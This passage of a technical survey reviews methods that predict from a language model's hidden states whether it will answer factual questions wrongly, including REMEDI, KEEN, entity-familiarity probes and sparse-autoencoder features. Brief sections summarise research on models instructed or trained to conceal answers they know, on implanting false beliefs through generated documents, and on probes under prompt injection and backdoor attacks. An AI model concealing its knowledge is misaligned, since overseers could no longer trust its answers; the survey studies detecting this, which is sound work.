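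Because the directions do not depend on the prompt, someone checking thousands of facts can compute them in advance. Each check then takes only two dot products.

### How well it predicts errors

Hernandez and colleagues tested the detector on CounterFact under two conditions. In the prior-knowledge condition, the prompt contained only a question about the entity, with the true attribute as d_attr and the false one as d_dist. In the contextual condition, the prompt first stated the false attribute, as in "The London Bridge is located in Arizona." Here the false attribute was d_attr and the true one was d_dist, and the detector had to predict whether the model would favor London despite the statement.

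They compared REMEDI with three other ways of scoring the same pairs of attributes. Identity encoding uses the averaged hidden state of the attribute's text, without W and b. The fact probe has almost the same formula as REMEDI, but it is trained to recognise true facts in hidden states. The shortcut probe learns to predict which answer the model itself prefers. They also trained a classifier directly on examples of the model's errors, to indicate what is possible with labelled failures.

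| Method, on GPT-J | Prior knowledge: F1 | Prior knowledge: φ | Contextual: F1 | Contextual: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity encoding | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Fact probe | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Shortcut probe | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| REMEDI on a model with random weights | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained on errors | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

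REMEDI did better than the fact probe in both conditions, which is some evidence that training on the model's output helps. The shortcut probe was clearly better than REMEDI at predicting errors of prior knowledge, but it had the advantage of being trained to predict the model's own answers. In the contextual condition, REMEDI did slightly better than the shortcut probe.

All of these methods perform far worse than the classifier trained on errors. GPT-J ranked the false attribute above the true one in 816 of the 5,000 test records, or 16.3%. At that error rate, REMEDI's F1 of 0.39 and φ of 0.26 imply that only about a quarter to two-fifths of its warnings were correct. Hernandez and colleagues describe the procedure as not extremely accurate.

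The random-weights control has the highest F1 of any method that compares attributes, probably because of its error rate. A model with random weights should not favor true attributes over false ones, so it should be wrong about half the time. Flagging half the questions at random would then give an F1 of 0.5, compared with only 0.25 on the trained GPT-J. The control's φ stays close to 0 in both conditions.

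### Other models and the choice of layer

The results were weaker in the other two models:

| REMEDI on | Prior knowledge: F1 | Prior knowledge: φ | Contextual: F1 | Contextual: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

In GPT-2 XL, REMEDI was barely better than guessing, and identity encoding did slightly better, with φ values of 0.11 and 0.05. In Llama-2-13b, only REMEDI, of the four methods, scored a φ above 0.02 in either condition. The detector worked best in the middle-sized model, although Hernandez and colleagues conclude that effectiveness increases with model size. Some of the editing results do support their conclusion.

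REMEDI requires choosing which layer to edit and which layer to read the entity's hidden state from. To choose where to edit, the researchers trained an editor at every layer of GPT-J and compared the editors on 1,000 held-out records. They chose layer 1 for CounterFact, where early layers worked best, and layer 12 for the occupation task, where early and middle layers did about equally well. They then kept the directions from these editors and tried reading the hidden state at each layer. On CounterFact, later layers gave slightly better predictions.

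These choices fit Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the early layers add an entity's properties to its hidden state. An edit that overrides a stored fact probably needs to come before those layers finish adding properties, while a detector has to read the hidden state after the stored facts have been added. The researchers made the first choice using records from the evaluation set, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

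### From stored facts to stated facts

Hernandez and colleagues trained the CounterFact editor on entity names with no sentence before them, but it predicted context override in GPT-J about as well as errors of prior knowledge (φ of 0.24 and 0.26). They take this as evidence that the model encodes facts from training and facts from the prompt in a shared form. If so, researchers could train one detector for both failures.

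The evidence for this is limited. In Llama-2-13b, φ fell from 0.19 to 0.07 when the fact came from the prompt. The GPT-J result also has another possible explanation. REMEDI compares two alignments, and a very strong association between London Bridge and London could lead it to predict an override whether or not the state encodes Arizona. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the alignment with Arizona rises when the prompt mentions it, and that this rise predicts the answer.

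The entity's representation can also be right when the output is wrong. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) describes probes that extract whole statements from a model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The extracted statements remained faithful to the prompt under prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias, even when the models' responses did not. A detector that checks only whether the stated fact reached the representation would miss these errors.

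In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how often the correct answer can be decoded from a model's internal state when its output is wrong. They tested Pythia, a family of small open models. Each prompt assigned tasks to six entities, added distracting text and then asked for one entity's task. The fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model chose the wrong task in 272 of 400 trials. A probe at the last prompt token identified the correct task in 225 of those 272, whereas random guessing would be correct a sixth of the time.

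In a similar set of 271 errors, pushing the hidden state towards the task the probe identified corrected 174, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The decoded information can therefore affect the output, but this result does not show that the unedited model uses the same direction.

A correct probe reading also doesn't show where the model went wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample with two possible answers. Suppose the model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses A because its score is higher, yet B's score reveals the correct answer every time. A probe on the hidden state could therefore be right on every error even if the model lost no information between that state and its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia's final hidden state and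 another on its output scores, and found no clear advantage for the hidden state on the fully trained model's errors.

### Knowing the answer in advance

To test for a fact with REMEDI, the user must already know the correct attribute and supply a distractor, a requirement that Hernandez and colleagues list among the method's main limitations. Someone asking a chatbot for a bridge's location usually has neither. A system that already had the answer could give it to the user instead of predicting whether the model will.

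Some tasks meet the requirement. Before deploying a model, a company could audit it against a database of the company's products and record which facts the model fails to encode. The database supplies the correct attributes, and other entries of the same type can serve as distractors. A developer can also check whether a model has absorbed a fact from its prompt. The prompt supplies the attribute to look for, and the model's answer without the prompt is a sensible distractor because the model would give that answer if its prior knowledge overrode the prompt.

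The user also needs training examples in REMEDI's format and enough computing power to train an editor. Hernandez, Li and Andreas warn in their published REMEDI code that training an editor for the larger GPT-NeoX takes more memory than most single graphics processors have. Most of the original prompts are also too easy for stronger models. Hernandez and colleagues noted that GPT-4 handled them without editing, and that such models make errors on more complex prompts.

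In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a task close to the second one, checking that a model has absorbed a fact. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, either in the prompt or by training the model on 40,000 generated documents that assumed the fact was true. They then used a probe that separates true statements from false ones to classify a pair of statements, one with the false temperature and one with the real temperature. A fact passed only if the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false.

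Like REMEDI, this test compares two named alternatives, but its probe scores a complete statement instead of an entity's name. False facts from both prompts and training documents passed in most cases, except when they were as implausible as a new law of gravity. When a second model argued against the false fact, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the model trained on documents usually did not. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model will keep using a fact when something else in the conversation contradicts it.

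Slocum and colleagues also tried the opposite test, training probes to tell implanted falsehoods from real facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. The researchers caution that a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehood. For example, the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe could detect that.

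### Tests that need less information about the answer

A newer method needs a list of possible answers but does not need to know which is right. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic procedure in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The prompt contains a question and its options, and the method, called PIR (Probe of Internal Recognition), takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly, it computes one direction:

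w = average of (state of the correct option − mean state of the wrong options)

For a new question, the option whose state has the largest dot product with w is the one the model recognises as correct. REMEDI uses a separate direction for each attribute, such as being in London, whereas PIR uses a single direction for being the right option. Computing w still requires questions with known answers.

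Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. PIR identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models could not answer correctly, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, where chance is 0.25. After Dingeto used training methods that remove knowledge, recognition of the removed answers fell to the level seen on questions the models could not answer. PIR can therefore help distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but does not output.

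Dingeto also tested whether the direction affects the output. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. So the model uses this information to some extent, although most answers did not change. All this evidence comes from models that Dingeto instructed or trained to conceal answers, or that others had modified to do so. Ordinary errors may look different inside the model, and the options in the prompt let it identify an answer that it might never produce without them.

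It is also possible to ask what the hidden state encodes for a relation without listing any answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a separate linear map for each of 47 relations, such as "plays the instrument". The map turns the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" into an estimate of the final hidden state from which the model would produce "trumpet":

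estimated final state = β W_r s + b_r

Here s is the subject's hidden state, and β is a constant that corrects the scale. The researchers obtained W_r and b_r from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect the model's final hidden state. Applying the map at every layer gives what they call an attribute lens, which lists the most likely answers for that relation and can show a fact that the model never outputs.

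For almost half of the relations, the map's top answer matched GPT-J's own answer more than 60% of the time. For others, such as the name of a company's chief executive, the map often failed even though GPT-J answered correctly. A lens that shows no chief executive for a company is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. The researchers tested only facts that GPT-J got right, fewer than half of the 9,696 factual examples they collected, so the results do not measure how well the lens would predict errors.

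More recent work has found linear encoding of attributes more widely. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a probe for each relation to predict the attribute from the last subject token, then tested each probe on entities absent from its training data. The probes found a signal in all five language models and all five categories of entity. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that a linear map works to the extent that the attribute is prominent in the enriched hidden state, which would explain why some relations are harder to decode than others. If this is right, a linear test could miss facts that the model encodes faintly but can still retrieve.

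The most flexible approach replaces the probe with a second language model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A user could in principle ask such an oracle which location the hidden state encodes for London Bridge, without training an editor or choosing a distractor. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a fact would not show that the fact is missing from the hidden state.

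## Estimating how much a model knows about an entity from its name

A detector doesn't need the correct answer if it estimates how much the model knows about an entity overall, instead of testing for one fact. Gottesman and Geva built such a detector, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), which needs only the entity's name. For "Napoleon", it predicts what share of common questions about Napoleon the model will answer correctly. If the predicted share is low, a system could look up documents before answering any question about him.

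### How KEEN works

KEEN computes its score in five steps:

1. The model processes the prompt "This document describes Napoleon". The neutral opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states often have biases that could distort the score.
2. KEEN takes the hidden state at the last subject token from three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, these are layers 35, 36 and 37.
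3. It rescales every number in these hidden states to lie between 0 and 1. The lowest value of that number across a set of entities becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. It averages the three rescaled vectors into one vector, z.
5. A linear probe converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(θ · z), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here θ is the list of learned weights. If θ · z is 0.4, the score is 0.60, so KEEN predicts the model will answer about 60% of questions correctly. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between the score and the share of questions the model got right. Without the sigmoid function σ, the scores tended to cluster around 0.5.

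To measure the share of questions a model actually answers correctly about each entity, Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each from facts in the Wikidata database. They asked each question in several ways, accepted alternative names for the answer, and counted the question as correct if the model answered any version correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered 8 of 12 questions (67%) about George Washington. With only about five questions for a typical entity, one lucky guess can change the share by almost 20 percentage points, which limits how accurately any detector could predict it.

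Because the prompt contains no question, a developer can score a list of entities in advance. A live system would need software to find the entity in the user's question, and a short extra pass through the model if the entity has no stored score.

### How well the score predicts accuracy

For the held-out entities, Gottesman and Geva report Pearson correlations, for which 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

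| Model | KEEN | Probe on attention output | Probe on MLP output | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Squaring these correlations shows that KEEN accounts for a third to a half of the variation in accuracy across entities. The probes on attention and MLP outputs used only the last layer, so their lower correlations may partly reflect the choice of layer.

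The researchers also trained KEEN to predict how factual a model's biography of a person would be. They measured factuality with FActScore, which splits the biography into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. KEEN's predictions correlated with FActScore at 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. A version of KEEN trained only on the question data still reached 0.60 to 0.62, so its score transfers from answering questions to writing biographies.

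Page views may be a better predictor than they appear, because a few famous entities have far more views than the rest. Using a thresholded logarithm of the views raised the correlation with the factuality of Vicuna's biographies to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN remained ahead in every other comparison.

KEEN's scores also vary less than the model's actual accuracy. They are generally too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking entities than for predicting the model's exact accuracy on each one.

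### Hedging and forgotten facts

If KEEN measures knowledge, its score should be low for entities about which the model replies "I don't know". Gottesman and Geva found that in Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B, an entity's score tended to be lower when the model declined to answer more questions about it.

Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, raised its accuracy on the target entity by an average of 0.16 and the entity's KEEN score by an average of 0.18. The probe that produced these scores was trained before the fine-tuning, so what it had learned still tracked knowledge after the model's weights changed.

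Fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions about other entities, but their KEEN scores barely changed. The researchers selected 85 such entities, for which average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied each entity's hidden states from an intermediate layer directly into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original average.

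The entity's representation still contained the facts, but the fine-tuned later layers prevented the model from using them. KEEN correctly scored how much the model encoded about these entities, but its scores mispredicted how the model would answer. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the model has the knowledge than that it will answer correctly.

### Telling real entities from invented ones

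Some detectors of this type predict only whether an entity is familiar. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced the subjects of factual prompts with invented names from similar backgrounds. They counted how often each name in a sample appears in the Pile, the training text for the Pythia models. Depending on the relation, the median count was 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones.

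A linear probe on the last subject token distinguished the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layer, earlier than the layers KEEN uses. But the models still tended to complete sentences about invented people with specific details, such as a named birthplace, even when a vaguer completion like "his hometown" would have been safe.

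Spelling can reveal that a name is invented. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a probe to distinguish 1,200 real Polish people and cities from 240 made-up ones. The probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token of a question such as "Who is this person?", asked in Polish. Its AUROC was between 0.859 and 0.934 in the largest model from each of four families. A classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.786, so much of the separation is possible without access to the model.

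Recognising that an entity exists is also different from knowing much about it. For real entities, the probe's scores rose with Wikipedia page views in Bielik and PLLuM, two model families adapted to Polish, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11. Training on Polish text seems to explain the difference, since the correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 in the PLLuM model made by training it further on Polish.

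The familiarity probe could still predict some wrong answers about real entities. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Bielik-11B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 for semantic entropy, which required generating five answers. The probe's AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen3-14B is less reliable because that model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of the 240 real entities in the test.

### Known-entity and unknown-entity features

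KEEN and these probes learn from labelled examples which pattern to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns to split hidden states into simpler parts without labels, and researchers then look for parts that correspond to something they recognise.

The autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state x into a longer list of numbers, a, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

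rebuilt x = a W_dec + b_dec

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are all learned. JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (number of entries in a that are not zero)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of a at zero. Each entry of a is called a feature, or latent. Its value is the feature's activation, and the matching row of W_dec is the feature's direction. A hidden state is roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. One feature might be active mainly on text about basketball, and another on German words.

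In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched such features for signs that a model recognises an entity. They used published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess correctly about an entity it doesn't know or be asked for the wrong attributes of one it does.

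For each feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of an entity's name:

separation score = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with it active

A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.70. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. To find features that work for any type of entity, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature scoring 0.5 on all four types would beat one scoring 0.9 on players but 0.1 on cities. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

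The best scores in Gemma 2 2B rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The selected known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

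Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later used the two features to classify 800 held-out entities, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. These scores required no extra training to combine features, but a trained probe may do just as well. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger reasoning model. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.814 and a linear probe reached 0.887, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable in that test. The feature has the advantage that a researcher can inspect the text on which it is active.

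### Causing refusals and inventions

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features to see whether the model's behaviour would follow. To strengthen a feature, they added its direction, d, to the hidden state:

new x = x + α d

They made this addition at the last subject token and at the tokens that close the user's message, with α large enough to make the added vector about twice the size of the hidden state. The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, but the test used the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer.

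On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

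The features also affected recall. According to Geva and colleagues, attention carries an entity's attributes from its name to the last prompt token. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that do this in Gemma 2 attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature lowered this attention, even for famous entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature raised it. A model that does not recognise a name may therefore retrieve less from it, as well as being more likely to refuse.

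When the researchers asked the models whether they were sure they knew an entity, the models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the features moved the answers in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown entities. The researchers also found a separate feature, measured after the whole question, that helps predict wrong answers.

Brzezinka got a similar result in Gemma-4-12B without an autoencoder, by steering the model along a direction computed as the average hidden state for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Steering against this direction raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering along it lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies. Random directions of the same size mostly produced garbled text. The other three model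 families in the study never refused, although probes could distinguish real from invented entities in all of them. A warning from outside the model would be most useful for models like these.

### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others while the model processed a prompt, then changed some of them to test their explanation.

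"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude declines to answer by default. The format of a chat between a user and an assistant activates features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that", and unfamiliar names strengthen these refusal features. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, known-entity and known-answer features suppress the refusal features, and it answers "basketball". For the fictional Michael Batkin, the refusal features stay active and Claude apologises. Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, and it sometimes expressed uncertainty about Jordan when those features were weakened.

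This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

An informal attempt to find the same circuit in the base version of Gemma 2 2B had mixed results. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, copying 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. Many of these features could encode basketball itself, so this does not isolate a general recognition signal. The post also reports 106 features that were active for all three famous people tested and for none of the unknown entities. Removing them lowered the probability of "basketball" by 1.8 percentage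 points, less than removing 535 random features did. However, a base model isn't trained to refuse, so it may not have this circuit.

### Whether models normally rely on these features

Pushing a feature far beyond its usual values can have effects that the feature doesn't have in ordinary use. Che and Li first reproduced the steering result, raising the share of unanswered questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature at the last subject token to a value near the 95th percentile of its natural activations. This raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value produced by the original steering raised the share by 12 points.

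They also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma left the questions about unknown entities unanswered 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown entity to the known one reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

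Another experiment kept the entity the same and changed its name. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the prompt used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. The information that helps the model answer is present at the end of the name, but most of it lies outside this one feature. A detector should therefore score the name the user typed, because a score for the common name could be too high for an alias.

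Other attempts to control refusals with a single feature have failed. In Vicentino's experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, strengthening one feature did not affect whether the model refused appropriately. Removing 200 features changed its answers but raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77%. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The probe made no ranking errors on 100 questions in Gemma 2 2B, but amplifying an unknown-entity feature by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals. Their feature came from layer 22, whereas Ferrando and colleagues steered with one from layer 15, which may explain some of the disagreement.

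These failures matter less for predicting errors than for controlling the model, because the features and probes still separate known from unknown entities in each study. But a model may not refuse when its unknown-entity feature is active, and strengthening the feature slightly may not make the model appropriately cautious.

### One score for every question

An entity score does not show which facts a model is missing. In an example from Gottesman and Geva, a model's score of 0.55 for Napoleon does not show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. Some questions, such as how exercise influences mental health, have no clear entity to score.

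Take Allan Peiper, a former cyclist born in the Australian state of Victoria, who appears in the examples by Srinivas and colleagues. Suppose a model knows Peiper's profession, sport and nationality but not the birthplace. It answers three of four questions correctly, so a perfect KEEN score would be 0.75:

| Question about Peiper | Model's answer | Entity score | Warning if score is below 0.5 | Warning if score is below 0.8 |
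|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | Right | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Sport | Right | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Nationality | Right | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Birthplace | Wrong | 0.75 | No | Yes |

Any threshold that flags the birthplace question also flags the other three. The labelling rule of Ferrando and colleagues has the same limitation, because two correct attributes are enough for it to label Peiper a known entity.

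This also limits how well the score can predict individual errors. If the model answers only one of four questions correctly about a second cyclist, perfect entity scores for the two cyclists would be 0.75 and 0.25. The eight questions include four failures and four successes, which make 16 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher risk score in nine pairs and the lower score in one. The other six pairs are ties because both questions concern the same cyclist. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16, or 0.75, even though the entity scores are perfect.

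The choice of questions also affects the labels. If a test asked only for birthplaces, the model would appear to know nothing about Peiper. Because a model may recognise someone through one fact and fail a question about another, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognise people and other entities, uses one open-ended question. An open question reduces that problem for measuring recognition, but it does not help a detector decide whether to trust a particular answer.

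Anthropic's researchers found a real case of the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently prevented an appropriate refusal.

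KEEN also does not detect context override. It scores the name in its own neutral prompt, so Anita's score would be the same whether or not the user's prompt mentioned her law office.

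## Predicting from the question whether the answer will be right

Unlike an entity score, a detector that reads the hidden state at the last prompt token can score a question about Allan Peiper's sport differently from one about his birthplace, because that state reflects the whole question. It also works on questions that name no entity.

### Early predictors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output layer produced the score at the last prompt token. They fine-tuned the whole model along with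 this layer, so their predictor is not a probe.

On held-out TriviaQA questions, the largest model's score had an AUROC of 0.864. The score also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho. After training on trivia alone, the predictor transferred unevenly to other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.928 on simple arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems.

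Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states at the last prompt token, without changing the model itself. For Llama2-7B, the network predicted whether a response would be hallucinated with an average accuracy of 84.3% across 15 types of task. Its accuracy was 76.9% on translation and 96.0% on number conversion. The researchers labelled a response only when three automatic measures of its quality agreed, which probably made hallucinated responses easier to distinguish from the others. When they asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it nearly always replied yes.

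This predictor also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on question answering, it was right 73.3% of the time on new question-answering tasks and 65.1% on translation. A version trained on translation was right on only 37.5% of question-answering examples.

### The difference-of-means probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, applied a simpler probe to six newer open models. They collected hidden states at the last prompt token and marked the models' greedy answers in the usual way, but they did not fit the probe's weights. Instead, they averaged the hidden states that preceded right answers to get μ_true, and those that preceded wrong answers to get μ_false. The difference between these averages is the correctness direction:

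w = μ_true − μ_false

To score a new question, they subtracted the midpoint of the two averages from its hidden state, h, and measured how far the result extends along w:

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ_true + μ_false) / 2

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with μ_true = (2, 1) and μ_false = (0, 1), and a new question produced the state h = (1.6, 3).

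w = (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0), so ‖w‖ = 2

μ = (1, 1)

h − μ = (0.6, 2)

score = (0.6 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 2 = 0.6

The score is positive, so the new state is closer along w to the average for right answers. Its second number is far from both averages but does not affect the score, because both averages have the same second number. The score of 0.6 is a distance, not a 60% probability that the answer will be right.

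The researchers chose this probe to test whether a single direction separates right from wrong answers, not to maximize accuracy. It ignores how the hidden states spread around their averages, so a probe with fitted weights might separate the two groups better.

### Results on six models

The researchers learned each model's direction from TriviaQA and tested it on five other sets of questions. Three were factual and asked for the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, or the country that won a particular Olympic gold medal. The other two were GSM8K and a set of single arithmetic operations, such as 5 plus 2. All required free-form answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely than in a multiple-choice test.

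| AUROC of the TriviaQA direction | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Single operations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
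| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction works on all three new factual sets, though less well on medals. It also predicts success at single operations, even though it was derived from trivia questions. On GSM8K, its predictions are close to chance for every model. Llama 3.3 70B has the best results on TriviaQA and medals, but one large model isn't enough to establish that the signal gets stronger with size.

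These AUROCs measure how well the direction ranks questions, and the ranking can remain good on a new subject even if the threshold no longer works. For Ministral 8B, the direction ranked city questions well (AUROC 0.840), but the classifier's accuracy on them was only 0.500 with a threshold chosen on TriviaQA. Accuracy was 0.774 when the researchers learned both the direction and the threshold from city questions.

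### Stated confidence and text-only predictors

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two alternatives that do not use hidden states. One is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, that it can answer the question. On TriviaQA, these percentages had an AUROC of only 0.502 to 0.643, and the direction did better than they did for every model on every factual dataset. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the direction on single operations (0.913 against 0.835) and on GSM8K (0.598 against 0.499).

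The other alternative is a prompt-only baseline, a predictor that uses the question's text but not the model's internal state. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these numbers which questions a given model would answer correctly.

This text-only predictor had a higher AUROC than the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 0.852 and the direction scored 0.804. For the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the direction scored 0.826 and the text-only predictor scored 0.759. On the three new factual sets, the direction scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Qwen on the medal questions, where the direction scored 0.586 and the text-only predictor scored 0.622.

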